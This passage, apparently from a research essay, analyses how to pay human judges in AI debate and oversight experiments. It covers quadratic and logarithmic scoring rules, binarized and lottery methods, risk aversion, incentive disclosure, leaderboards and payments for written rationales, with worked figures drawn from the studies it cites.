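Up to a constant factor, *f*′(*r*) is 1/*r*, so the rate is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which equals (*p* − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)). The denominator is positive for any report between 0 and 1, so this rate also changes sign exactly at the true credence. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A judge who reports 50% scores −1 bit whichever answer is correct, and a judge who reports 100% for the correct answer scores 0.

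These are two of infinitely many such rules. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, show that researchers can choose any smoothly rising payments for credences on one side of 50% and calculate payments for the other side that make the whole rule proper. Published scores also differ in sign and scale. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats a score as a loss, so lower is better. Some versions of the Brier score add the squared errors on both answers, which doubles the loss on a two-answer question.

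### What an exaggeration costs

For the quadratic rule, the expected score works out as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

The judge's report appears only in the last term, so the expected cost of misreporting is the square of the difference between the report and the belief. Saying 90% when one believes 70% costs 0.2² = 0.04 points, or 4 cents if the top score is worth a dollar. For the logarithmic rule, the expected cost is

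*p* · log₂(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) · log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the same exaggeration it comes to about 0.22 bits. The table gives the expected cost of several reports for a judge whose true credence is 70%.

| Reported credence | Cost under the quadratic rule (points) | Cost under the logarithmic rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
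| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.009 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 0.09 | unlimited |

The quadratic rule scores in points and the logarithmic rule in bits, so their penalties for exaggeration are easier to compare as shares of the gap in score between saying 50% and being rightly certain. That gap is 0.25 points under the quadratic rule (from 0.75 to 1) and one bit under the logarithmic rule. A judge who believes 70% but says 90% loses, on average, 16% of the gap under the quadratic rule and 22% under the logarithmic rule. If the judge says 99%, the losses are 34% and 112%. The penalties are therefore similar for moderate exaggeration but very different for claims of near certainty.

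Under both rules, small exaggerations cost a judge almost nothing. A judge who believes 70% but reports 75% loses, on average, a quarter of a cent from a dollar bonus under the quadratic rule. With any smooth proper rule, the expected score peaks at the honest report and is nearly flat close to it, so halving a small exaggeration cuts the expected loss to about a quarter.

This is convenient for judges who round to the nearest ten, because they lose at most a quarter of a cent on average. But a judge who likes to sound decisive can also overstate their confidence by ten points and lose only a cent. Researchers can increase that loss by offering a larger bonus, although even a $10 bonus raises it to only 10 cents. The proofs show which report earns the most on average, but not whether real judges will find it or care about such small sums.

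### Turning scores into money

Under the quadratic rule with a maximum bonus of one dollar, a judge who reports 70% confidence in an answer earns 91 cents if it is right and 51 cents if it is wrong. A judge who reports 90% earns 99 cents or 19 cents, and one who claims certainty earns a dollar or nothing. Someone who reads nothing and reports 50% earns 75 cents either way.

A judge who has done no work can thus earn three quarters of the top payment. Researchers can change the scale because, as Neyman notes, a proper rule stays proper if they multiply every score by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. If they subtracted 75 cents from each payment and multiplied the result by four, a report of 50% would earn nothing and correct certainty would earn a dollar, but a judge who was certain of the wrong answer would lose $3. The researchers would have to collect that money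 from the judge or take it out of base pay.

The logarithmic rule is harder to turn into cash payments because its losses have no limit. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6 bits, one who puts 99.9% on it scores −10 bits, and one who puts 100% on it scores minus infinity, which no base payment can cover.

Setting a floor on scores, for example by treating every score below −3 bits as −3, gives confident judges a reason to exaggerate. A judge who is 80% sure expects −0.72 bits from an honest report. If the same judge claims certainty, the score is 0 four times out of five and −3 once, an average of −0.6. With this floor, any judge whose true credence is above about 71% does better by reporting 100%.

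Researchers can instead limit the reports, for example to between 1% and 99%. Judges whose credence is within that range still do best to report it, and anyone surer than 99% reports 99%. The largest loss is then 6.6 bits. But if the researchers want to pay between nothing and a dollar, each bit can be worth only about 15 cents. A judge who says 50% earns about 85 cents, so going from ignorance to near certainty earns about 15 cents more, compared with nearly 25 cents more under the quadratic rule.

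The logarithmic rule may still be worth the trouble if extreme credences matter. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to a dollar, being wrong at 99.9% confidence instead of 99% lowers a judge's pay by less than two cents, while the logarithmic score falls by more than three bits. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the person asking cares about the difference between low and extremely low probabilities. Someone who plans to act without checking whenever a judge is 99% sure would care about that difference.

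### Rewarding judges who look for evidence

A judge who hasn't opened the transcript can honestly report 50%. Researchers also want judges to gather evidence before reporting, and proper scoring rules always give judges some incentive to do so.

Under the quadratic rule, an honest judge with credence *p* expects a score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). This is a U-shaped curve, with a minimum of 0.75 at *p* = 50% and a maximum of 1 at either end. A judge cannot expect unseen evidence to raise their credence on average, because anyone who expected that should have raised it already. But the evidence can raise it in some cases and lower it in others. Because the curve bends upwards, the judge's expected score is then higher, on average, after seeing the evidence than before.

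Neyman attributes the general result to the mathematician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1971 that every proper rule has an expected-score curve that bends upwards in this way, and that every such curve produces a proper rule. The payments for a report are found from the straight line that touches the curve at that point. The line's height at 100% is the payment if the answer proves right, and its height at 0% is the payment if it proves wrong. At 70% on the quadratic curve, these are 0.91 and 0.51, as in the dollar bonus above.

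The shape of the curve determines how much a given piece of evidence is worth. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a judge who either makes an effort and sees some evidence or does neither. The paper shows that when payments can vary only between fixed limits, such as nothing and a dollar, the rule that rewards the effort most has a V-shaped curve with its point at the judge's starting credence.

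If that starting credence is 50%, the V-shaped rule is an ordinary accuracy bonus, in which the judge picks an answer and earns a dollar if it is correct. Evidence can raise the expected value of this bonus much more than that of the quadratic one. When evidence moves a judge from 50% to either 90% or 10%, the expected accuracy bonus rises from 50 to 90 cents, a gain of 40 cents, while the expected quadratic bonus rises from 75 to 91 cents, a gain of 16. With weaker evidence that moves the judge only to 60% or 40%, the gains are 10 cents and 1 cent. In general, if the best rule gives an expected gain of *c* dollars, the quadratic rule may give as little as *c*², so its relative disadvantage is greatest when evidence is weak.

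The accuracy bonus loses this advantage when the judge starts out favoring one answer. Suppose a judge begins 70% sure of answer A, and the evidence will move this to 80% or 60%. The judge will choose A either way, so an accuracy bonus gives no reason to look. A V-shaped rule with its point at 70% could offer a choice of two bets, one paying 43 cents if A is correct and the other paying a dollar if B is correct. At 70%, both bets are worth about 30 cents on average. At 80% the judge takes the bet on A, worth 34 cents, and at 60% the bet on B, worth 40 cents. Looking at the evidence therefore raises the judge's expected pay by about 7 cents, compared with 1 cent under the quadratic rule.

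To set those odds, researchers have to know the judge's starting credence, which is realistic in some oversight experiments. Michael and colleagues report that their judges began with credences between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, because they could not guess the plot of a story they had not seen. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* gives some support to the quadratic rule when researchers cannot know the starting credence. It proves that no other rule that ignores the starting credence can guarantee more than 32 times as much incentive as the quadratic rule. This limit is loose, and the true difference may be much smaller.

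A V-shaped rule is only weakly proper, since all reports on the same side of the starting credence earn the same. Adding a small curved component makes it strictly proper and hardly reduces the incentive to examine the output. Researchers could pay most of the bonus for accuracy and a little according to the quadratic rule. The smaller the curved part, though, the less money judges lose by exaggerating their confidence.

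The mathematics also applies to batches of questions. Suppose a judge starts at 50% on ten questions, and studying the material will settle just one of them, but nobody knows in advance which. If a dollar is split evenly across the ten answers, settling one question adds 5 cents to expected pay. If the judge can instead choose one question to count for the whole dollar, it adds 50 cents. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves that letting people choose this way is optimal in symmetric cases. But the proof assumes that they decide only whether to study the batch as a whole. A judge who can study questions one at a time would have little reason to continue after finding one sure answer.

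Neyman and colleagues model effort as a series of small steps. A predictor has to state the probability that a coin will land heads, and can first flip it as many times as they like at a fixed cost per flip. The coin's bias is unknown, with all values equally likely. The predictor stops when another flip would cost more than it would add to the expected score, and that gain depends on how sharply the expected-score curve bends. With a $1 quadratic bonus and flips that cost a hundredth of a cent, a predictor with a fair coin would flip it about 50 times. Raising the bonus to $16 would increase this to about 200 flips, which would only halve the typical error.

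The choice between standard rules matters less than this effect. Neyman and colleagues calculate that, when expected payments are equal and each flip costs little, the logarithmic rule leaves an average error about 3% above the lowest possible, and the quadratic rule about 10% above. The quadratic rule would need about a third more money to match the logarithmic one. However, the comparison allows unlimited losses under the logarithmic rule, so its full advantage might not be achievable with cash payments.

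The best scoring rule depends on the assumptions. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers a researcher who does not know what kind of evidence people can obtain and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Either the quadratic or the logarithmic rule can be optimal, depending on the scenario. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that when people learn over several periods, rewarding a correct guess may not produce the most effort.

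A debate example shows why the number of steps matters. A judge is 70% sure after one round, and another round is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 50%. The judge's chance of earning an accuracy bonus is 70% now and would still average 70% after the next round, so the bonus gives no reason to continue. Another round adds 0.04 points to the expected score under the quadratic rule and about 0.15 bits under the logarithmic rule. An accuracy bonus can give judges the strongest incentive to start reading but none to resolve a remaining doubt.

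### The logarithmic score in debates

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a logarithmic score with a fee for long sessions:

score = log₂(*r*) − 0.05*t*

Here *r* is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. If judges could continue a debate indefinitely without a fee, the debaters could eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. The fee was meant to make judges stop when another round would teach them too little. It doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty, because the fee is already fixed when judges report their final credence.

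The researchers asked judges to maximise their average score, which counted towards a leaderboard but not their hourly pay. A very bad score could hurt a judge's reputation but not their pay, which avoided the problem of unlimited financial losses. However, the incentive was only as strong as a judge's wish to rank well. To help judges choose a credence, the software showed the score they would receive for it under each of the two possible answers.

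A judge who looks one round ahead should continue only if the expected gain in information exceeds 0.05 bits. At 70%, with a round that is equally likely to lead to 90% or 50%, the calculation has three steps:

- Stopping now gives an expected logarithmic score of 0.7 · log₂(0.7) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3) = −0.88 bits.
- After the round, the expected score is −0.47 bits at 90% and −1 bit at 50%, an average of −0.73.
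- The round therefore gains about 0.15 bits and costs 0.05, so it is worth about 0.10 bits.

At 99.4% confidence, a judge's expected score is only about 0.05 bits below a perfect score. Even a round that settled the question completely could add no more than that, so above 99.4% no round is worth its fee.

Well below that limit, the fee is a bigger obstacle than it appears. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because they reasoned that a judge at 90% would benefit from another round even if confidence rose by only two points. The expected score is about 0.07 bits higher at 92% than at 90%, but a judge who expected to end up at 92% should already say 92%. A round that is equally likely to lead to 92% or 88% raises the expected score by only about 0.003 bits. To be worth the fee, a round would have to move the judge up or down by about 7.5 points from 90%, or about 13 points from 50%.

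Besides avoiding the unscored time and effort of another round, judges may have stopped early because doing so sometimes maximised their score. Michael and colleagues found that human debates conveyed only 0.09 bits per round on average, not far above the scoring penalty for each round.

A judge who looks only one round ahead can also choose wrongly, because the first round might change little by itself but lead to a question that settles the matter in the second. The judge should then compare the expected gain from both rounds with their total fee of 0.10 bits. Few people could do this calculation reliably during a debate.

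The score depends only on the judge's final credence, but the debaters could see the judge's credences in earlier rounds too. A judge could therefore pretend to favour one side to provoke the other into producing better evidence, without penalty. Michael and colleagues say that judges had no reason to misreport in earlier rounds because the rule would be proper for those reports too, but the rule was not applied to them. Researchers who want to study how credences change during a debate would have to score a randomly chosen round or accept that some earlier credences may be tactical.

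The debaters' score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their assigned answer. It included no fee, because Michael and colleagues did not want debaters who expected to lose to argue badly so that the debate would end sooner.

### The seven-point slider in the two-turn study

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a simpler way to tie cash payments to confidence. Their judges, freelancers from Upwork, reported their confidence on a seven-position slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on either side meant being slightly, moderately or completely confident in that side's answer. The researchers began with a payment scheme called "simple abstain" and switched to another, "encourage abstain", when judges reported more confidence than expected.

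| Slider position | Simple: correct | Simple: wrong | Encourage abstain: correct | Encourage abstain: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Slightly confident | +$0.30 | −$0.05 | +$0.35 | −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident | +$0.45 | −$0.30 | +$0.40 | −$0.33 |
| Completely confident | +$0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.45 | −$0.55 |

Parrish and colleagues also calculated what a judge who always used the same position would earn from 200 judgments, and these totals confirm the payments for a slightly confident correct answer. Under the simple scheme, a judge who was right half the time would earn $25, or 100 × $0.30 minus 100 × $0.05. Under the other scheme, a judge who was right 65% of the time would earn $33.60, or 130 × $0.35 minus 70 × $0.17.

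The slider works as a menu of bets. For a judge with credence *p* in the likelier answer, the expected payments in dollars under the simple scheme are:

- Abstain: 0.15
- Slightly confident: 0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.35*p* − 0.05
- Moderately confident: 0.45*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.75*p* − 0.30
- Completely confident: 0.60*p* − 0.60(1 − *p*) = 1.20*p* − 0.60

Each expression is a straight line on a graph, and the judge should choose the line that is highest at their credence. The best choice changes where two lines cross. The lines for abstaining and slight confidence cross when 0.35*p* − 0.05 = 0.15, so slight confidence is better above *p* = 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Moderate confidence becomes the best choice above 0.25/0.40, or about 63%, and complete confidence above 0.30/0.45, or about 67%. The same method gives the switching points for the second scheme.

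| Best position changes to | Simple: calculated | Simple: stated | Encourage abstain: calculated | Encourage abstain: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly confident | 57% | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| Moderately confident | 63% | – | 76% | – |
| Completely confident | 67% | 70% | 81% | 85% |

The stated thresholds are higher because Parrish and colleagues compared the positions at intervals of five percentage points. Sixty per cent, for example, is the first value they checked at which slight confidence earns more than abstaining. A judge who followed the stated thresholds, and otherwise chose the best position, would lose little to this rounding, at most 1.5 cents per judgment under the simple scheme and two cents under the other.

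Like a proper scoring rule, the slider gives a judge who wants to maximise expected pay no reason to choose a position that misstates their credence. However, it gives much less detail. Under the simple scheme, judges who are 68% sure and judges who are 99% sure should both report complete confidence. The three levels of confidence divide the range from 57% to 100% very unevenly, and two of them together cover only about ten points. "Encourage abstain" separates the levels a little more and starts complete confidence at 81%, but the pay still doesn't distinguish a fairly sure judge from one who has found conclusive evidence.

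The change of scheme also reduced the reward for effort. Under the simple scheme, a judge who has read nothing does best to abstain, and earns 15 cents. Reading enough to become 75% sure raises the expected payment to 30 cents, a gain of 15 cents. Under "encourage abstain", the same judge earns 20 cents for abstaining and can expect 22 cents after reading, a gain of only 2 cents. For a judge who becomes 90% sure, the gain is 33 cents under the simple scheme and 15 cents under "encourage abstain". By paying more for abstaining and less for confident correct answers, the researchers gave judges less reason to claim unjustified confidence, but also less reason to look for the evidence that would have justified it.

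## How people report confidence when they are paid for it

The proofs that proper scoring rules reward honesty assume that judges want the highest expected score. But many people give up a little expected pay to avoid a bad result, and some care about things the formula leaves out, such as looking decisive.

### How caution pulls reports toward 50%

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble that pays the same on average. Suppose a risk-averse judge is 80% sure of an answer and can earn up to a dollar under the quadratic rule. An honest report pays 96 cents if the answer is right and 36 cents if it is wrong, which averages 84 cents. A report of 74% pays about 93 cents if the answer is right and 45 cents if it is wrong, which averages 83.6 cents. By reporting 74%, the judge gives up less than half a cent on average and gets about nine cents more if the answer is wrong.

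A simple model of this caution is that the judge values money by its square root, so four times the money is worth only twice as much. The honest report is then worth 0.8 × √96 + 0.2 × √36 = 9.04, and the report of 74% is worth 0.8 × √93.2 + 0.2 × √45.2 = 9.07. No other whole-number report is worth more, so the researchers would record six points less confidence than the judge has. A judge who enjoys risk would overstate their confidence instead.

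The example treats the bonus as the only money the judge has. A judge who saw a dollar as a tiny addition to their savings would hardly shade their report. In experiments, however, people are often cautious even with small sums. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, offered 120 people in Melbourne nine choices between 5 Australian dollars for certain and some chance of winning 10. Seventy-two turned down more gambles than someone who cared only about the average payoff would have.

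### Paying in chances of a prize

One remedy is to pay judges in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in cents. Hossain and Okui (2010), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe a general version of this idea, which had appeared in simpler forms since the 1980s. For a question with two answers, the binarized scoring rule works as follows:

1. The judge reports a credence *r* in one of the answers.
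2. The researchers check the answer key and calculate the squared error, which is (1 − *r*)² if that answer is right and *r*² if it is wrong.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
4. The judge wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise wins nothing.

The chance of winning the prize is one minus the squared error, which is the quadratic score. A judge who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the answer is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong. If the judge really is 80% sure, the overall chance of winning is 84%, and reporting 74% instead reduces that chance to 83.6%.

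With cash payments, the lower report bought the judge a milder loss. Here it buys nothing, because every report ends in either the full prize or no prize. If *P* is the overall chance of winning and *u* measures how much the judge values an outcome, the judge's expected utility is

*P* · *u*(prize) + (1 − *P*) · *u*(nothing)

This rises with *P* for anyone who would rather have the prize, however cautious they are, and the honest report gives the highest *P*.

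Hossain and Okui note that the rule fails if the judge has something else at stake on the same question. An accuracy bonus would be such a stake. A risk-averse judge who will earn a bonus if the answer is right values the prize more if the answer is wrong, and so has a reason to understate their confidence. Researchers can avoid this by drawing at random whether to pay for the choice or for the stated confidence.

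Another approach keeps the cash payments and corrects the reports afterwards. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, first ask each person about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 74% for an event they know to be 80% likely, the researchers can treat a later report of 74% from that person as 80%. Hossain and Okui object that the extra questions take time, and that people may not be equally cautious in both parts of the experiment.

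Hossain and Okui compared their binarized rule with the quadratic rule in a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the exact mix of colours among 100 balls and stated the probability that a ball drawn at random would have a certain colour. Each answered one paid question under each rule. Judged by average squared error, students were typically off by about 13 percentage points under the quadratic rule and about 10 under the binarized one. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one. Hossain and Okui left out about a tenth of the reports as missing or abnormal, but say that other exclusion criteria gave similar results.

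Erkal and colleagues repeated the test without leaving out any reports and compared people who had seen only one of the two rules. Among risk-averse participants, the average error was 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. Among participants who were neutral about risk or enjoyed it, the average error did not differ significantly between the rules.

Risk aversion explains only part of why participants' reports were too close to 50%, because risk-neutral participants' reports were also too close under both rules. On the questions where the true probability was 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%, honest reports would have been 32.5 points away from 50% on average. Risk-neutral participants averaged 26 points under the quadratic rule and 23 under the binarized rule, while risk-averse participants averaged 19 and 25.

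### When explaining the incentives made reports less truthful

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, proposed testing payment schemes meant to encourage honesty by checking whether people who know more about the incentives report more honestly. They applied this test to the binarized rule, which had become popular among economists.

The participants, students in Pittsburgh, saw a red urn and a blue urn. The researchers told them the chance that a computer had picked the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely it was that the computer had picked red. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize. What else participants learnt varied by group, with about 60 people in each.

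In the table, a false report is any report that differs from the stated chance. The last two columns cover only the questions where that chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

| What participants learnt besides "accuracy pays best" | False reports, all questions | False reports, chance not 50% | Reports moved toward 50%, chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
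| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| How the draw works, in words only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

People who saw the exact chances gave false reports about twice as often as people who did not, and most of the increase came from reports that moved toward 50%. The average false report in the group with full information was off by 17 points.

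The numbers on the screen help to explain why. Someone who knew the chance of red was 80% could see that lowering their report to 70% would cut their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn was red, and raise it from 36% to 51% if it was blue. This lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, because the red urn is four times as likely, but it can look worthwhile because the possible gain is 15 percentage points and the possible loss is only 5. One participant explained in a questionnaire that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

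The calculator helped people who had trouble combining the two chances. Danz and colleagues estimate that this difficulty caused about a quarter of the false reports in the group with full information. They attribute another 38% to the task itself, since people made that many errors without seeing any chances. They attribute the remaining 37% to some other response to the incentives, such as wanting to be covered whichever outcome occurred. Risk aversion, measured in a separate task, did not predict who gave false reports.

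Another group started with no details but learnt after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. This feedback made them less truthful, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the last two rounds, when the stated chance was not 50%, 27.5% of reports had moved toward the nearer extreme and only 8.7% toward 50%. These figures fit poorly with Danz and colleagues' description of the result as the same pull to the middle.

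Repeating a number is much easier than judging an argument. The participants also made harder estimates, after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn, but the researchers could not tell precisely what anyone believed in these cases. When the draws pointed moderately to one urn, 11.6% of reports from people who saw the exact chances were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of reports from people who did not.

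When people report 50% but believe something else, the measured difference between groups shrinks, as it does when people guess at random. In a second experiment, Danz and colleagues asked students how likely they were to have won a four-person arithmetic contest. When students weren't given details of the incentives, men rated their chances 15 points higher than equally skilled women did. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher comparing judges' confidence after debate and after consultancy could miss a real difference in the same way.

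The quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues found that explaining the quadratic rule raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% on questions where the chance was not 50%. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

### How much to tell judges

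These results suggest that researchers who want accurate credences should tell judges that honesty pays best and leave out the numerical details of the payment rule. Few participants seem to want those details. Of the 60 who were told only that honesty pays best, just one asked for the payment rule when given the chance at the end.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice even though their data support it. If people are honest only while they don't know the incentives, something else must be making them honest. They may trust the researchers or be following the instructions. Because every group could win the prize, the experiment cannot show whether a polite request with flat pay would have worked as well. Danz and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones.

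Withholding information about the incentives is also difficult when judges work for weeks and see their results. The group that received feedback reached the false-report rate of the fully informed group within four rounds. The score display in the debates run by Michael and colleagues was much like the one that led Danz and colleagues' participants to make false reports. The debate judges received a logarithmic score rather than cash, so they may have reacted differently, but the display's effect should be tested separately.

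A reasonable compromise is to describe the procedure in words, without a table of payoffs, and give the full formula to anyone who asks. The group given only a verbal description did nearly as well as the group given no description. Researchers also have a reason to keep the binarized rule, because it makes "honesty pays best" true for anyone who wants the best chance of the prize, whereas the same statement is bad advice for a cautious judge under the quadratic rule.

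### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

Judges may find it easier to report their confidence through choices. A judge can choose between a bet that pays a prize if their answer is correct and a lottery for the same prize with known odds. A judge who prefers the bet to a 60% chance of winning the lottery, but prefers a 70% chance to the bet, is between 60% and 70% confident in their answer.

To get a precise figure, researchers can ask for the odds at which the judge would switch from the bet to the lottery, and then draw the lottery's odds at random. The judge gets the lottery if its odds are above the stated switching point, and the bet otherwise. A judge who is 70% sure but says 80% gets the bet when the draw is 75%, even though the lottery was the better choice. If the same judge says 60%, a draw of 65% gives them the lottery when the bet was better. Judges therefore do best by reporting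 honestly. As with the binarized rule, they can only win the prize or not, so a cautious judge has no reason to misreport.

The method is easier to explain than a squared error, but its incentive is weaker. With all odds equally likely, a judge with credence *p* who reports *r* lowers their chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule. A report ten points away from the judge's credence lowers that chance by half a percentage point.

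Evidence is mixed on whether people report more honestly under the bet-or-lottery method. Danz and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Holt and Smith in which a version of the method did better than the quadratic rule. But participants paid by the quadratic rule saw a table of payoffs, while the other instructions did not spell out how each report would affect the chance of winning, so the difference could come from what people knew. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested the bet-or-lottery method with and without details of its incentives, and found that the details increased false reports with this method too. She attributes the increase to misunderstanding, and found no difference in the time people spent.

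Asking for less detail allows a stronger incentive. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above a cutoff that matters for the research. If a company plans to accept answers without further checks when a judge is at least 80% sure, the judge could make a single choice between the bet and an 80% lottery. A judge who is 70% sure and takes the bet lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points, whereas saying 80% under the binarized rule would lower it by one point. However, the researchers cannot tell a judge who is 81% sure from one who is certain.

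### Judges who did not want to abstain

Participants in Danz and colleagues' study often reported confidence closer to the middle of the scale when they saw the payoffs. Judges in the two-turn debate study tended to do the opposite, abstaining less often than Parrish and colleagues expected.

After a pilot round, Parrish and colleagues paid the judges $5 each to answer a survey, and 28 of the 32 did. Several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The answers were not anonymous, and the researchers were about to choose half of the judges for the main study, so some may have held back other reasons. For example, a freelancer who hopes for more work might worry that "I don't know" looks like poor performance. The researchers told the judges that they would not disqualify anyone for abstaining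 often.

The researchers then switched to the "encourage abstain" payments and, at the same time, sent judges a note saying that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task. Abstentions rose from 7 or 8% of judgments to between 20% and 26%. Either change could have caused the rise, because the new payments gave judges more financial reason to abstain and the note may have corrected some judges' misunderstanding of the task. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to send the note to some judges before changing the pay.

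The survey also shows why correcting reports for risk aversion may not be enough. Judges may move their reports toward 50% to protect a bonus, or avoid 50% to look competent. These two biases need opposite corrections, and the same person may show both on different questions.

### Why leaderboards can reward exaggeration

A leaderboard, like the one Michael and colleagues used, can distort the confidence judges report, much as a prize for rank distorts which answers they choose. A judge who wants to come first may improve their chances by reporting a confidence that lowers their expected score.

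Suppose ten judges answer the same ten unrelated questions and are all 70% confident in the same answers. If everyone reports 70%, they tie under the quadratic rule, and each has a one-in-ten chance in a draw for first place. If one judge instead reports 75% each time, that judge's expected score falls by only 0.0025 points a question. But the judge now finishes first whenever at least eight of the ten answers are correct, which happens 38% of the time, almost four times the original chance. If the others notice, they have a reason to exaggerate even more.

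Real judges differ in skill and often see different questions, which makes the effect of a small exaggeration less predictable. The incentive to exaggerate then depends on a judge's rank. Someone far behind near the end can catch up only through an unlikely run of bold, correct reports, and loses little by falling from eighth place to tenth. Even the logarithmic rule's heavy penalties do not deter a judge who is already last. The leader may prefer to avoid large risks.

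Researchers can give judges feedback without making them compete by showing each judge only their own average score and how it has changed. If researchers want to offer a prize, they can give each judge a separate draw with odds that depend only on that judge's score, as the binarized rule does.

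## Paying judges for written reasons

A judge's credence shows how sure the judge is, but not why. Two judges may both report 80%, the first because a quotation settles the question and the second because one debater wrote better. Researchers can tell them apart by asking for a rationale, but then have to decide what to pay for it.

### What a rationale is for

Having to give a reason may make judges think before they answer. It also makes guessing less profitable. Suppose a judge earns 5 cents a question. Someone who clicks at random every three seconds earns $60 an hour, while someone who reads for 27 seconds earns $6.67. If judges must also paste in a supporting passage, and finding a plausible one takes the guesser 20 seconds, the guesser's earnings fall to $7.83 an hour, only slightly more than the careful reader's, even if nobody checks the passages.

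Rationales also make judgments easier to check, if someone reads them. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether web pages were relevant to a search. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in a passage saying the dogs on the page needed new homes. A second worker noticed the contradiction and corrected the rating.

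Reasons can also help when the answer key is faulty. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, the crowdworkers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official ratings. The official ratings came without reasons, so the researchers could not explain the disagreement, and they switched to a different set of ratings for the main study.

A good written reason doesn't prove that the judge understood the question, though a bad one can expose a guess. A judge may choose first and look for support afterwards, so the reason given may have nothing to do with the choice. This is easy in a debate because the transcript already contains arguments for each answer. A judge persuaded by a wrong answer may also sincerely cite a genuine quotation and explain it well.

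### A flat payment for each reason

The simplest scheme is a flat supplement for each rationale, whatever its quality. In their pilot, McDonnell and colleagues paid 5 cents for a rating and 10 cents for a rating with a rationale. They expected the rationale to double the time, as it had in an earlier study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. But experienced workers soon took about the same time on both tasks, so the researchers paid 5 cents for either in the main study.

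The main study covered 700 web pages and three designs, with five judgments per page in each. In the standard design, workers only rated the page. In the rationale design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In the two-stage design, one worker gave a rating and a rationale, and others then confirmed or changed the rating. The table shows how often the result matched the official rating on whether the page was relevant.

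| Design | Judgments used per page | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 65% |
| Rationale | 1 | 80% |
| Two-stage | 1 and a reviewer | 85% |
| Standard | 5 combined | 86% |
| Rationale | 5 combined | 92% |
| Two-stage | 1 and four reviewers, combined | 96% |

The researchers ignored the content of the rationales when they calculated the figures for the rationale design, so the 15-point difference between single workers came only from requiring a rationale. The requirement added little time for experienced workers. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without, although their first few tasks took much longer. They made up 8% of the workers and supplied about half of the judgments.

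Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked whether the rationale design had simply attracted more experienced workers. They found that it had not, based on the 43% of the data they still had. Experienced workers were right 78.5% of the time with rationales and 63% without, while other workers were right 74.7% of the time with rationales and 61.5% without.

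However, Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may also have affected the results because workers who expected the rationale task to take longer could avoid it or quit partway. If careless workers were the most likely to leave, those who remained would be more accurate even if giving a reason hadn't changed anyone's thinking.

A flat supplement pays judges for filling in the box, whatever they write. Some workers wrote "N/A". In about 10% of cases, workers typed a fixed sentence that the researchers had provided for pages where the text didn't help, such as those made up mostly of pictures. Some also used it for pages they considered irrelevant, which was reasonable, because a single passage can show that a page is relevant but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant.

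The researchers still required a rationale for irrelevant pages, because otherwise workers could have saved effort by calling pages irrelevant. Similarly, if judges of AI outputs had to give reasons only for rejecting an answer, they could earn the same money more quickly by accepting everything.

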